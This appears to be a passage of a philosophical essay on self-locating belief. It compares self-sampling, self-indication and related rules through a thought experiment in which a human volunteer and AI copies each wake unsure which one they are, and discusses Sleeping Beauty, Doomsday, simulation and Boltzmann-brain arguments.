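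She might keep her credence in heads at one half, because the coin was fair and somebody was going to wake either way. Her credence in being the human is then 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/10), or 0.55. If an engineer proves to her that she is the human and not one of the nine copies, 0.5 remains for heads and 0.05 for tails, so her credence in heads rises to 0.5/0.55, or 10/11. This is self-sampling, which means reasoning as if one were a random member of the reference class in whichever world is actual. The reference class is the set of observers one counts oneself among, in this case the human and any copies.

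She might instead treat waking as a clue. Ten subjects wake after tails and only one after heads, so perhaps being awake favours tails by 10 to 1. This is self-indication, which treats one's own existence as evidence for worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number. Each of the eleven candidates then gets a credence of 1/11. Two of them are human, one under heads and one under tails, so her credence in being the human is 2/11, or about 0.18. If the engineer then proves that she is the human, only those two candidates remain, equally likely, and her credence in heads becomes 1/2.

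*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2021) compares these rules with a third, compartmentalized conditionalization. A subject who follows it discards every world in which nobody has her evidence, keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining worlds, and divides each world's probability equally among the people in it who have her evidence. A human wakes whichever way the coin lands, so the engineer's proof rules out neither world.

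| Rule | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in being the human | Credence in heads after learning "I am the human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 0.55 | 10/11 |
| Self-indication | 1/11 | 2/11 | 1/2 |
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | 1/2 | 0.55 | 1/2 |

Anyone who accepts center indifference cannot have one half in both the first and last columns and get from one to the other by Bayes' rule. If a subject finds heads and tails equally likely after learning that she is the human, Bayes' rule requires that "human, heads" and "human, tails" had equal credence beforehand. Center indifference gives each of the nine copies the same credence as "human, tails". There are then eleven equally likely possibilities, and the coin landed heads in only one of them. So she has to accept a credence in heads of 1/11 when she wakes, accept 10/11 when she learns that she is the human,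 or give up Bayes' rule.

### What each rule costs

Self-sampling seems least plausible when the engineers delay the toss. Suppose they wake the volunteer, prove to her that she is the human, and toss the coin at noon. Only if it lands tails do they start nine AI copies of her, each of which experiences the same morning she did. If these later copies belong to her reference class, self-sampling implies that, before the toss, she should be 10/11 confident that a fair coin will land heads.

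The same reasoning produces the Doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended most strongly, according to *The Noonday Argument* (2021). A person's birth rank is the number of humans born before her. If she treats hers as a random draw from all the ranks there will ever be, a low rank is more probable if human history is short, so she should expect it to be short. Isaacs and colleagues imagine a device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life on Earth in 2200. If it fails, humanity will last a billion years and spread through the universe. Self-sampling makes someone alive today nearly certain that the device will work, because if it failed, people in her position would be a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lives.

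Self-indication avoids this result because the larger number of people in the long history cancels the smaller chance of being an early one. But it favours populous worlds even before any other evidence is considered. If tails meant a million copies, the volunteer would wake with a credence of about one in a million that a fair coin had landed heads. She could have predicted this the evening before, when her credence in heads was still one half. That violates Reflection, the principle that your credence now should match what you expect your rational credence to be later.

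Carlsmith defends self-indication over self-sampling and identifies the Presumptuous Philosopher as the most prominent objection to self-indication. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, and a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with a trillion times as many observers is almost certainly true. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting that the philosopher is right. Isaacs and colleagues are also unhappy with such verdicts, but they don't regard that as decisive.

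Compartmentalized conditionalization seems to avoid both problems, but Bostrom argues against its pair of answers in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). His example is about men who are unsure of the colour of their beards, but the argument works equally well here. Before the engineer speaks, the subject knows that she might learn she is a program, which would prove that the coin landed tails. Since that would lower her credence in heads to 0, learning that she is the human must raise it, and a subject who plans to stay at one half ignores this.

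Isaacs and colleagues suggest a further problem in a footnote. Suppose each subject rolls a die after waking, the copies' simulated dice land independently, and our subject rolls a four. The probability that somebody rolls a four is 1/6 if the coin landed heads and about 0.84 if it landed tails, when there are ten rolls. By this rule, her credence in heads drops from 0.5 to about 0.17. Any other number would have lowered it by the same amount, so she could have predicted the drop before rolling. With more detailed evidence than a die roll, her credence in heads approaches 1/11, which is what self-indication gave her to begin with.

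The rule also fails for subjects who can't always tell what their evidence is. Dogramaci and colleagues show this with three states of experience, S1, S2 and S3. As with the three stiff necks described earlier, people can distinguish only S1 from S3. The coin decides whether there is one subject, in state S2 (heads), or two, in states S1 and S3 (tails). However the coin lands, someone is in S1 or S2, and someone is in S2 or S3, so each possible subject should keep heads at one half. But under the rule, the subject in S1 weighs the S2 candidate against the S1 candidate alone, while the subject in S2 weighs it against the S1 and S3 candidates together. Both comparisons can give one half only if the S3 candidate's starting credence is zero.

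Most of this debate has been about a problem called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, self-indication gives a credence of 1/3 in heads, which is Elga's answer, and self-sampling gives 1/2, which is Lewis's. If she then learns that it is Monday, self-indication gives 1/2 and self-sampling gives 2/3, even if the researchers won't toss the coin until Monday night. Dogramaci and colleagues describe a variant in which tails leads to a duplicate instead of a second waking, which is the scan case with a coin toss determining whether a copy is made.

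Some philosophers hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be one half both before and after she learns the day. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, defends the account behind compartmentalized conditionalization. He admits that it has counterintuitive consequences, but thinks they are milder than those of Elga's view and no worse than those of Lewis's. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, proposes a hybrid view and denies that it really violates Bayesian conditionalization. According to the forum post *Sleeping beauty should remain pure*, which disputes the proposal, he argues that Beauty before she learns the day and Beauty afterwards are at different moments and occupy different positions, so their credences can't conflict. This removes the inconsistency, but it also removes much of the reason to expect her later beliefs to depend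 on her earlier ones.

### Who else is in the reference class?

The figures for self-sampling came from counting only the human and the copies, but the reference class could be much wider or narrower. *The Noonday Argument* says it could range from all possible sentient beings to only people exactly identical to your current self. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a critique of self-indication, says the problem of choosing a class plagues the whole field, but Isaacs and colleagues point out that it affects only self-sampling. Under the other two rules, observers who lack your evidence don't affect the result, so someone who knows that she is human needn't decide whether to count pangolins or supercomputers.

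In the coin example, the choice of reference class can make self-sampling give the same answers as either of its rivals. If the class contains only subjects with exactly the same evidence, the human is alone in it once she knows who she is, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2, as with compartmentalized conditionalization. If the class contains everyone on Earth, roughly eight billion people, nine more observers hardly change the total, but being one of the laboratory's subjects is about ten times as probable under tails. As with self-indication, a subject who finds herself in the guest room should then have a credence of about 0.18 in being the human, and about 1/2 in heads after learning that she is.

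Dogramaci and colleagues report that defenders of self-sampling use this effect to make its treatment of future coin tosses less embarrassing. The effect helps only if the copies that depend on the toss would be a small share of all observers. If tails meant a thousand copies for every person on Earth, someone who learned that she was human would again be about 99.9 per cent confident of heads.

A convincing example of Leslie's supports a fairly broad reference class. Under a plan, three people of one sex grow up in one century and five thousand of the other sex in another. A woman who knows she is part of the plan, but not which sex had the large batch, should think the large batch was almost certainly female. Her sex is evidence about the others even though she was never unsure of it, so the class seems to include people unlike her. But she reaches the same answer using self-indication,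 because five thousand people have her evidence if the large batch was female and only three do if it was male. The total number of people is the same either way, so the example can't help us choose between self-sampling and self-indication.

### Copies that may have no experiences

The number of observers can be uncertain even when the number of programs isn't. Suppose the volunteer knows that the engineers will start nine programs, but her prior probability that no program can have experiences is one half. She is the only observer if none can, and one of ten if they all can. Her credences are the same as in the coin example, with "no program has experiences" in place of heads.

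A case in Bostrom's chapter shows why programs without experiences don't count. A man is in one room, and a coin toss decides whether a second room contains another object. If that object would be another man, then under self-sampling, the first man's knowledge of which room he is in bears on how the coin landed. If it would be a rock, his knowledge has no bearing on the coin, because nobody could wonder whether he was the man or the rock. A program without experiences may be able to talk, but it is no more a candidate for who someone might be than the rock is.

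For a subject who hasn't yet learned which one she is, the two main rules differ in what they average. With self-sampling, she works out her credence in being the human for each possible number of conscious copies and averages the results. With self-indication, she averages the number of conscious copies first:

credence in being the human = 1 / (1 + expected number of conscious copies)

For nine programs and a prior of one half, the expected number with experiences is 4.5, so self-indication gives a credence of 1/5.5, or 2/11, in being the human. The two rules can give very different answers. Suppose the engineers start 999 programs and the volunteer is 90 per cent confident that no program can have experiences. Self-sampling gives a credence of about 0.90 in being the human, and self-indication gives about 0.01. Someone who accepts self-indication can therefore be fairly sceptical about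 machine consciousness and still have to conclude that they are almost certainly a program.

Neither rule fits well with the idea that machine consciousness is a question for science or philosophy of mind. With nine programs and a prior of one half, a subject who relies on self-indication becomes 10/11 confident that programs have experiences just by waking up. A subject who relies on self-sampling becomes 10/11 confident that they don't when she sees the cut on her thumb that the engineers forgot to copy. It is strange that a cut thumb could be such strong evidence, but this result is easier to defend than the one in the coin case, because no known chance contradicts it.

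### From being human to few conscious AIs

If we replace the coin with the future of AI, the step from "I am the human" to "probably heads" becomes an argument that conscious AIs will be few. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, takes the reference class to be all conscious observers anywhere in space and time, and argues that we should expect to be fairly typical members of it. But animals vastly outnumber humans, so a human is not a typical observer even on Earth. Pereira responds by weighting each moment of experience by how much consciousness it contains. He compares this to saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, although there are more countries than oceans.

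He then considers AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. If people create one such system, he argues, they or it will probably create many. If those systems are conscious, they will account for most of the consciousness there ever is, and human minds will be as atypical as mouse minds seem to us. Since we should expect to be typical, he concludes that we probably won't create superintelligent AI. Pereira stresses that the argument suggests only that there may be an obstacle, such as human extinction or an unexpected technical difficulty, and doesn't identify one.

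One way out is that the AIs might not be conscious. Pereira discusses John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating symbols, as a computer does. Pereira isn't persuaded, because neurons also fire without understanding anything. The forum post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* instead starts from the observation that one is human. If AI of human origin fills the future and is conscious, any observer should expect to be an AI, so finding oneself human is some evidence that those AIs won't be conscious. The author calls this a musing, and is more inclined to think that such reasoning is a poor guide to a civilisation's future.

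A commenter on the post puts numbers on the argument. In one universe, 10¹¹ humans create AI that kills them and grows into 10⁵⁰ conscious entities. In the other, the same number of humans create AI that isn't conscious. By self-indication, the enormous population of the first universe cancels the tiny chance of being one of its humans, so a human should think the two universes equally likely. By Doomsday-style reasoning, a human should be almost certain that she is in the second. The commenter objects that Doomsday-style reasoning would make half the humans wrong, but this is true only if both universes exist. In that case, self-sampling over everyone also gives equal odds, since the same number of humans live in each. If only one universe exists, the humans are either all right or all wrong, and counting how many are wrong can't settle which rule they should have used.

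Compartmentalized conditionalization doesn't support the argument either, because some humans exist whether or not conscious AIs follow them. So the argument needs self-sampling and a reference class that includes the AIs. Bostrom's chapter lists superintelligent computers among the borderline cases, along with angels and gifted chimpanzees. There is a strong reason to include the copies in the scan case, because a subject may be one of them. A reader of Pereira's paper, by contrast, knows she isn't a superintelligence. She could still follow Leslie and include observers she knows she isn't, but Leslie's example didn't require self-sampling.

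What a subject has learned also matters. The copies in the scan case seem to be human when they wake up, so seeming to be human is no evidence that there are few copies. Pereira's argument, by contrast, is about AIs who would know they weren't human. He considers whether future computers will mostly run simulations of people like us, which would make us typical again. He doubts it, partly because no computer can simulate a world as complex as its own in real time. But a simulation need only contain the people and whatever they notice. Pereira accepts that a simulation could hold more minds than the world outside it, though he thinks those minds would probably have a less detailed world than ours.

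Burock (2025) raises a more basic challenge to counting only conscious beings. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* argues that people who reason this way must either admit that they regard observers as metaphysically special or concede that they have no reason to privilege one physical pattern over another. This challenge applies especially to the forum post, because its count treats conscious and unconscious AIs completely differently.

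The assumption that we are typical can also be a reason to expect more consciousness in the universe. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* argues that we should assume aliens are conscious if they behave in sophisticated ways, since otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious. The paper withdraws this assumption for machines designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness. The AI copy is hard to classify because it talks like the volunteer by reproducing the way she reasons, which is much more than superficial mimicry, but its engineers did set out to match her.

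### A small chance of very many simulations

Thomas argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than unsimulated, even if simulated people probably don't outnumber unsimulated people. The usual argument requires evidence that most people like us are simulated. He thinks this evidence is hard to get, because the proportion depends partly on how many people live outside all simulations, and people inside one would know little about that. He asks instead what we should expect if we are not simulated. In that case, our evidence about computers and our descendants' likely interests is evidence about the real world.

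Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody like you is simulated and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 simulated people like you for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or 10. Thomas proves that your odds of being simulated should be at least this high. In this example, "unsimulated, no simulations" gets nine units of credence and "unsimulated, many simulations" gets one. If there are many simulations, you are 100 times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated, so "simulated" gets 100 units. The odds of being simulated are therefore 100 to 10. They could be higher, because you might be simulated in a world that this calculation leaves out. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million simulated people for each unsimulated one would give an expected ratio of 1,000.

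The coin example follows the same rule. With self-indication, a subject who supposes that she is the human assigns tails a probability of 1/2 and expects 4.5 copies, and her odds of being a copy are 4.5 to 1. With self-sampling, she assigns tails only 1/11 on that supposition and expects 9/11 of a copy, and her odds of being a copy are 9 to 11. Both pairs of odds match the table. So Thomas's proof does not favour either rule, but the two rules can give different answers about whether the expected ratio is high. Consider a person who uses self-sampling and starts with a 10 per cent credence that there are 100 copies and one human, and a 90 per cent credence that there is one human alone. When she supposes that she is the human, her credence in the 100 copies falls to about 0.1 per cent, so her odds of being a copy are only about 0.11 to 1. For her, Thomas's argument works only if the chance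 of many simulations is still substantial after this correction.

Thomas also needs a suitable reference class, and he provisionally chooses people living on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. He describes a tension in this choice. A class that included every detail of your evidence would leave out nothing relevant, but few simulated people, if any, would belong to it. A looser class could contain enormous numbers of them, but then the rest of your evidence might bear on whether you are simulated. In the scan case, the engineers removed this tension by making the copies' mornings match the human's in every detail.

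This is also why Thomas doubts that discovering many simulations should make us more confident of being in one. People who make such a discovery belong to a narrower class, those whose own world contains simulations, and the ratio of simulated to unsimulated worlds may be lower in that class. In the earlier example of simulations within simulations, the discovery reduces this ratio from 10,100 to 100. Thomas notes that matters may be more complicated if the simulations contain duplicates of whoever finds them, as in the Dr. Evil case. If the engineers tell every subject that the coin landed tails, nobody can use the news to rule out being a copy. Each subject's credence in being the human then falls to 1/10, whichever of the three rules she used on waking.

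## May you assume by default that you are the human?

People trust their eyes without checking that their eyes work. Any check would rely on their eyes or on some other faculty they hadn't checked, so philosophers who reject scepticism usually hold that we may trust ordinary experience until we find a reason not to. A subject in the scan case might apply this to her identity. She seems to see a real ceiling and to remember a human childhood, so she could take herself to be the human unless she finds evidence otherwise. This policy, the human default, would let her keep a high credence in being human even though she knows the copy's experiences that morning match hers.

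The copy can also assume by default that it is the human, on the same grounds, and it will be wrong. A defender of the default can accept this. Perhaps each of us is entitled to trust only our own experience. A subject could then be justified in believing that she isn't mistaken, even though she knows that someone just like her is mistaken.

Dogramaci and colleagues make a good case for this view. They collect four explanations of why people may believe, before they have any evidence, that they are not deceived. One is that people who doubted this could not hope to investigate or understand anything. Another is that any argument that they are deceived undermines the reasoning it relies on. People may also have practical reasons to trust themselves, or they may have no alternative because they cannot believe that they are massively deceived. None of these explains why you should think that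 other people are undeceived. You can study the world while believing that many strangers are deluded.

Center indifference doesn't allow this difference between trusting yourself and trusting others. If it is true, you can be confident that you aren't deceived only if you are confident that most people with your evidence aren't deceived either. The four explanations support trusting yourself, but the principle requires trusting everybody, and Dogramaci and colleagues think its defenders can't explain why you should.

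The explanations concern total deception, so they are much weaker in the scan case, where the copy is mistaken about far less. A subject who suspects that she is the copy can still investigate the world, since she believes the same physics and history as before and can question the engineers. Her suspicion doesn't undermine the reasoning that led to it. It also isn't hard to believe that one is the copy. Egan's narrator believed he was the jewel once he had worked it out. She might still have practical reasons to think of herself as human, but these would depend on what is at stake that morning.

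### Low priors for misleading experience

In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz defends a default without relying on any of these explanations. He argues that hypotheses on which our ordinary methods fail deserve very low priors. Nobody should take seriously the possibility that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, even though the possible worlds where this happens fit all our evidence and there are at least as many of them as there are worlds that carry on normally. You should also dismiss the possibility that you are Napoleon on a battlefield and only seem to be typing in a café. Schwarz thinks that most simulation hypotheses resemble the Napoleon one, because a simulated person's senses mislead her about almost everything around her.

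Chalmers argues that simulated eyes are real. He also counts simulated trees as real because they play the right role in the world and in our experience, so a simulated person's belief that there are trees can be true. Schwarz isn't convinced, and he replies that such a simulation would still require a hidden outer world where the computer runs. He compares this to supposing that the café is full of angels who never interact with ordinary matter, and says we shouldn't add layers to reality unnecessarily. He admits that his argument begs the question against anyone who thinks we are simulated, but he sees no reason to argue on a sceptic's terms.

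Schwarz also thinks that our evidence favours the view that we are not simulated, because most programs that simulated a person would produce poorer and more chaotic experiences than ours. A subject in the scan case can't use this argument, because the engineers worked to make the copy's morning as rich as the volunteer's.

His argument against indifference uses an example from cosmology. According to some theories, the universe will last so long that particles will occasionally come together by chance to form a conscious brain with false memories, which exists briefly in empty space. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. In a long enough future, the ones with experiences exactly like yours would vastly outnumber the ordinary people with those experiences. Center indifference implies that if such a theory is right, you are probably a Boltzmann brain.

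Schwarz uses "Physics" to mean everything we think we know about the physical world, including that we live on a planet. A Boltzmann brain doesn't live on a planet, so the probability of Physics, given that you are a Boltzmann brain, is 0. But indifference makes it highly probable, given Physics, that you are a Boltzmann brain. Schwarz concludes that Physics must be improbable. We therefore have to give up either indifference or our trust in the methods that led us to Physics, and he thinks it is clear that we should give up indifference.

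The calculation depends on what "we" means. If Physics includes the claim that *I* live on a planet, it rules out my being a Boltzmann brain, and center indifference covers only candidates that remain possible. If the claim is only that some people live on a planet, Physics could be true even if I were a Boltzmann brain, so its probability on that supposition is no longer 0. The informal worry behind the calculation is more serious. A Boltzmann brain's memories of physics lessons arise by chance, so anyone who concluded from physics that she was a Boltzmann brain would lose her reason for believing that physics.

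### Two kinds of sceptical hypothesis

Schwarz treats two kinds of hypothesis alike, while Elga separates them. Elga allows a bias against ordinary sceptical hypotheses, which would make most of your beliefs about the world false, but not against self-locating hypotheses, which would leave those beliefs as they were and change only your place in the world.

Elga illustrates this with a story that the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that all of them are receiving input from a program called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". He already believes that the brains exist, so to suspect that he is one of them, he only has to change his view of where he is in the building. Elga thinks the man should take this suspicion seriously, and should be confident that he is a brain in a vat if very many brains have experiences that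 match his.

Schwarz replies that deceived and undeceived subjects can live in the same world, so a low prior for being deceived should apply within a world as well as between worlds. But his objection to extra layers of reality applies only between worlds, and both subjects in the scan case already believe the server and its conscious program exist.

His other reason, that misleading experience deserves little credence, could apply to candidates within a single world. But his examples don't test this, because the world would have to be much stranger than we think for everything to turn into plum jam or for Napoleon to hallucinate a laptop. A fair test needs two candidates in the same world who differ only in their location. Field's story is such a test, and many people share Elga's view of it.

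A person can also reasonably start with a very low credence in being an AI copy and still end up at one half. Suppose that one person in a million agrees to a scan, and each scan produces one copy. Before a subject considers her memories, the odds are a million to one in favor of her being human. She then recalls agreeing to a scan. Every copy has such a memory, but only one human in a million does, so the likelihood ratio is one in a million and her odds become even. To end up with a credence of 0.9 in being human, she would have needed initial odds of nine million to one, nine times what the number of copies supports. A low prior for being a copy is therefore not enough to justify the human default.

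### Does suspecting you are the copy undermine itself?

The worry about Boltzmann brains seems to apply to the scan case too. A subject believes there is a copy because she remembers the briefing. If she concludes that she is the copy, she must also conclude that she never attended the briefing, so she might seem to have lost her reason for believing there is a copy.

She hasn't lost it, because the copy's memories come from a volunteer who was at the briefing. They are wrong only about who attended. Elga compares this to receiving someone else's childhood memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. You should believe that somebody once held such a bear, even though you never did. He gives a similar answer to a referee who objected that if Dr. Evil trusts his memory of making brains in vats, he should also trust that he isn't one of them.

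Suppose we replace Physics in Schwarz's calculation with the claim that the engineers scanned a woman and started one copy of her. Given that the subject is the copy, this claim has probability 1, so she can give equal credence to being the woman and being the copy without doubting the plan. The result is much the same if the engineers run the copy next year. A subject who takes this possibility seriously must doubt that she knows today's date, but she has no new reason to doubt what happened at the briefing.

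Schwarz grants that some simulation arguments may also avoid undermining themselves. If Chalmers is right, a simulated person may have reliable methods for learning what exists around her and go wrong only about what doesn't exist, for example by concluding that there is no outer world. An argument that relied only on claims about what exists would then not undermine itself, though Schwarz would still reject its indifference principle. The scan case doesn't depend on Chalmers's view, because the copy's knowledge of computers and laboratories came from outside the simulation.

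The case would be different if the engineers had invented the copy's past. Suppose a program wakes with invented memories of a childhood and of a briefing about a scan. It may conclude that it is the copy of a woman asleep down the hall, but the briefing never happened, and the woman and the hall may not exist. A subject who suspects she is in this position can't rely on her memory of the briefing.

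Even so, her suspicion need not undermine itself. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, imagines that you take a pill from a bottle you think contains aspirin, and then read the label. It lists Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you trust your eyes, you should conclude that you took Labelscramble and therefore can't trust your eyes. But if you don't trust them, you seem to have no reason to think you took it.

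Elga shows that Bayes' rule gives a stable answer once we know what you believed beforehand. If you were sure that only Labelscramble could make you see those words, you should be certain that you took it. Seeing them is then evidence both that your eyes are malfunctioning and that they happen to be right this time. If you thought that many other things, such as other drugs, failing eyesight or a labelling mistake, were about as likely to make you see those words, you should be confident that something is wrong but not that you took Labelscramble. If you knew that Labelscramble makes people see random strings of 100 characters, while mislabelled bottles always carry the name of a real drug, the label would be almost decisive evidence that you had not taken it.

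A subject who suspects that her past is invented can reason in the same way. If people who invent pasts nearly always include a briefing about a scan, and very few humans have attended one, her memory of a briefing is evidence that her past is invented. But if they fill in pasts at random, a clear and coherent memory of a particular briefing is evidence that her past is real. Her beliefs are stable in both cases, but unlike the ordinary copy, she no longer has grounds for thinking that there is exactly one human and one copy, so she has no particular reason to choose a credence of one half.

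### Lessons from Boltzmann brains

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025), in *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain*, use Bayes' rule to argue that even strong evidence for vast numbers of Boltzmann brains like you would be no evidence that you are one. They start from a low prior probability that you are a Boltzmann brain and ask whether your evidence raises it. An ordinary person's experiences have to be coherent because they reflect a real environment. A Boltzmann brain forms by chance, so it could have any experience, including a meaningless jumble. Orderly experiences like yours are therefore less probable if you are a Boltzmann brain than if you are an ordinary person.

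This is consistent, even though the evidence supports the claim that there are many Boltzmann brains and that claim would make it more probable that you are one. Evidential support doesn't always carry over from one step to the next. For example, learning that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more probable that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 would make 3 or 4 more probable. But if the ball landed on 1 or 2, it can't have landed on 3 or 4.

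This method gives much less support to the human default. The copy's experiences are as orderly as the volunteer's, and a copy is far more likely than an ordinary person to remember agreeing to a scan. The evidence in the scan case therefore strongly supports being the copy, and whether a subject should still favour being human depends on how strongly she favoured it before considering that evidence.

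Dogramaci and Schoenfield also argued that center indifference has absurd consequences. They said it would limit how confident even a perfectly reliable observer could be that most brains with her evidence were Boltzmann brains. One premise was that if you are a Boltzmann brain, your evidence is random and so has no bearing on what proportion of the brains that share it are Boltzmann brains.

In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard shows that this premise is false. Suppose you remember tossing 100 fair coins and seeing them all land tails. Reliable people almost never have such a memory, but a Boltzmann brain that seems to remember 100 tosses is as likely to "remember" 100 tails as any other number of tails. Most brains with this memory would be Boltzmann brains, even if Boltzmann brains made up only 10 per cent of all brains with orderly experiences.

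Dogramaci and Schoenfield have since accepted much of this criticism. In a later draft with Goldstein and Hawthorne, they say that two of the earlier arguments had questionable assumptions, and that the third shows only that center indifference leads to scepticism in certain cases, which everyone already expected. The main remaining reason to reject center indifference is to avoid that scepticism.

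Pittard uses another run of tails to argue that evidence can outweigh even a reasonable presumption against scepticism. Suppose you collect 100 coins from fountains, sofas and shops, toss each one once in an empty wood, and see them all land tails. Before the tosses, you rightly gave almost no credence to the idea that you were in an extremely realistic dream. Now that idea may be more credible than the idea that the coins all landed tails by chance.

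He thinks very strong apparent evidence for Boltzmann brains could have a similar effect, though he grants the present evidence is too weak. You might suspect that your memories of the science were misleading for some reason you couldn't identify, without having to conclude that you were a Boltzmann brain.

In the scan case, a subject who accepts center indifference but refuses to doubt that she is human has to doubt that the copy exists. That doubt becomes less credible if an engineer tells both subjects that the program is running and shows them the records. Anyone who still keeps the human default then has to reject center indifference.

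### A discount for deceived subjects

Dogramaci and colleagues examine a rival principle called center bias. Two centers in the same world deserve equal credence unless only one is deceived, in which case the undeceived one deserves more. The deceived center gets *d* times the credence of the undeceived one, where the discount *d* is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller *d* means a stronger bias.

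Suppose that the human is undeceived and that all *n* copies are deceived. If the human gets credence *x*, each copy gets *dx*. These credences must add up to 1, so *x* + *ndx* = 1, which gives:

credence in being the human = 1 / (1 + *dn*)

| Number of AI copies | No bias (*d* = 1) | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

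This is a more moderate version of the human default. A subject with a discount of 0.1 thinks she is more likely to be the human if there are fewer than ten copies, and more likely to be a copy if there are more than ten. If there is one copy and she fails the dizziness test, which a copy is 80 times as likely to fail as a human, her credence in being human falls from 0.91 to 0.11. With a discount of 0, she would remain certain that she was human no matter how many such tests she failed or how many copies the engineers had made.

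But the principle that a subject is entitled to trust her experience gives no reason to choose one discount over another. With nine copies, a subject who chooses a discount of 0.1 thinks it only slightly more likely than not that she is human, while one who chooses 0.01 is fairly confident of it.

### What the discount costs

Center bias causes problems with coin tosses. In an example from Dogramaci and colleagues, one person lives on Monday in a green room and dies that night. Someone then tosses a fair coin, and a second person lives on Tuesday. If the coin landed heads, the second person's room is white but lit green, and they are deceived about its colour. If it landed tails, the room really is green. Nobody else ever exists.

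To apply center bias here, we need a rule for comparing worlds, and both self-sampling and self-indication have biased versions. Biased self-sampling gives each outcome of the toss a prior of one half and divides that half among the people who would exist, with a smaller share for anyone deceived. Biased self-indication adds a further possibility, the null center, in which the world is actual but you never exist. With a discount of 0.1, the priors are:

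| Possibility | Biased self-sampling | Biased self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and it is Monday | 20/44 | 10/40 |
| Heads, and it is Tuesday (deceived) | 2/44 | 1/40 |
| Heads, and you never exist | 0 | 9/40 |
| Tails, and it is Monday | 11/44 | 10/40 |
| Tails, and it is Tuesday | 11/44 | 10/40 |

Suppose you learn that it is Monday. Under biased self-sampling, your credence in heads should be 20/31, or about 0.65, although the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. The deceived person on Tuesday gets only a small share of the credence for heads, which leaves more of it for Monday. Unbiased self-sampling would give one half, because there are two people whichever way the coin lands.

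Biased self-indication fixes this. The two Monday possibilities have equal priors, so your credence in heads should be one half once you know it is Monday. It does this by making your existence less probable in worlds with more deception. Before you learn the day, the fact that you exist lowers your credence in heads from one half to 11/31, or about 0.35, so you should think the fair coin probably landed tails, the side that leaves nobody deceived.

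Bias also changes the credences in the earlier example, where the engineers make nine copies only if a coin lands tails. With a discount of 0.1, a subject's credence in being human rises from 0.55 to 0.76 under self-sampling and from 0.18 to 0.69 under self-indication. Compartmentalized conditionalization fares worse because it loses its defining feature once deceived centers get less credence, as Dogramaci and colleagues show.

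Another problem arises whichever rule you choose. Suppose your eyes are closed and you know the wall in front of you will look red when you open them. The wall is almost certainly red, but there is a tiny chance that trick lighting will make a wall of another colour look red. You are deceived only if the lighting is a trick and your eyes are open. With a discount of 0.1, your odds that the lighting is a trick should become ten times smaller when you open your eyes, although you see exactly what you expected. This violates Reflection, since you could have predicted the change. It also means you could become more confident that the lighting is normal just by choosing to look.

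Something similar could happen in the scan case if both subjects wake in complete darkness and the copy counts as deceived only when it seems to see the room. In the dark, each should have a credence of 1/2 in being human. When the lights come on, each should raise it to 10/11, even though both knew exactly what they would see. Both could therefore become confident of being human just by turning on the lights, and the copy would be wrong.

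One could avoid this by discounting whole lives instead of moments, so that anyone who will ever be deceived gets less credence from the start. Dogramaci and colleagues test this proposal with Harry and Sally, who wake with their eyes closed and have the same evidence. A fair coin decides whether both die or both live. If they live, Harry will hallucinate a red room and Sally will see a real one. Harry's early moments are now discounted only if he is going to live. Under biased self-indication with a discount of 0.1, each of them should be 20/31 confident of dying, although the chance is one half.

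Elga's coma case showed a problem with unequal credence in general. Violations of Reflection are another problem, and center bias can produce them even in an ordinary room where nobody has been copied or lost any memories.

### Is a copy that suspects it is an AI deceived?

All these calculations assume that we know who counts as deceived, which Dogramaci and colleagues think is hard to define. Suppose you know that a wall is white, and you press a button that shines red light on it, so that it looks red, as you expected. If a person is deceived whenever things are not as they look, center bias discounts the possibility that you are looking at a white wall in red light. With a strong enough bias, you would have to become confident that the wall was red, even though you had just turned on the light yourself. They raise the same question about Neo in *The Matrix* when he deliberately goes back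 into the simulation.

Center bias is supposed to determine which credences are rational, so it would be circular to say instead that people are deceived when the credences that are rational for them are inaccurate. Under that definition, you would not be deceived about the wall, because it would be rational for you to think it was white.

Another option is to ask how inaccurate people's credences would be if nobody applied a discount. This avoids the circularity, but Dogramaci and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect us from Boltzmann brains. Without a discount, people with evidence like ours would be largely agnostic about the external world, so the Boltzmann brains among them would not be very inaccurate and would hardly be discounted.

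In the scan case, this option doesn't favour the human. With one copy and no discount, both subjects have a credence of one half in being human. They are equally far from the truth, so neither deserves a discount. With nine copies, every subject has a credence of 0.9 in being a program. The volunteer is then much further from the truth than the copies, so she is the one who should be discounted.

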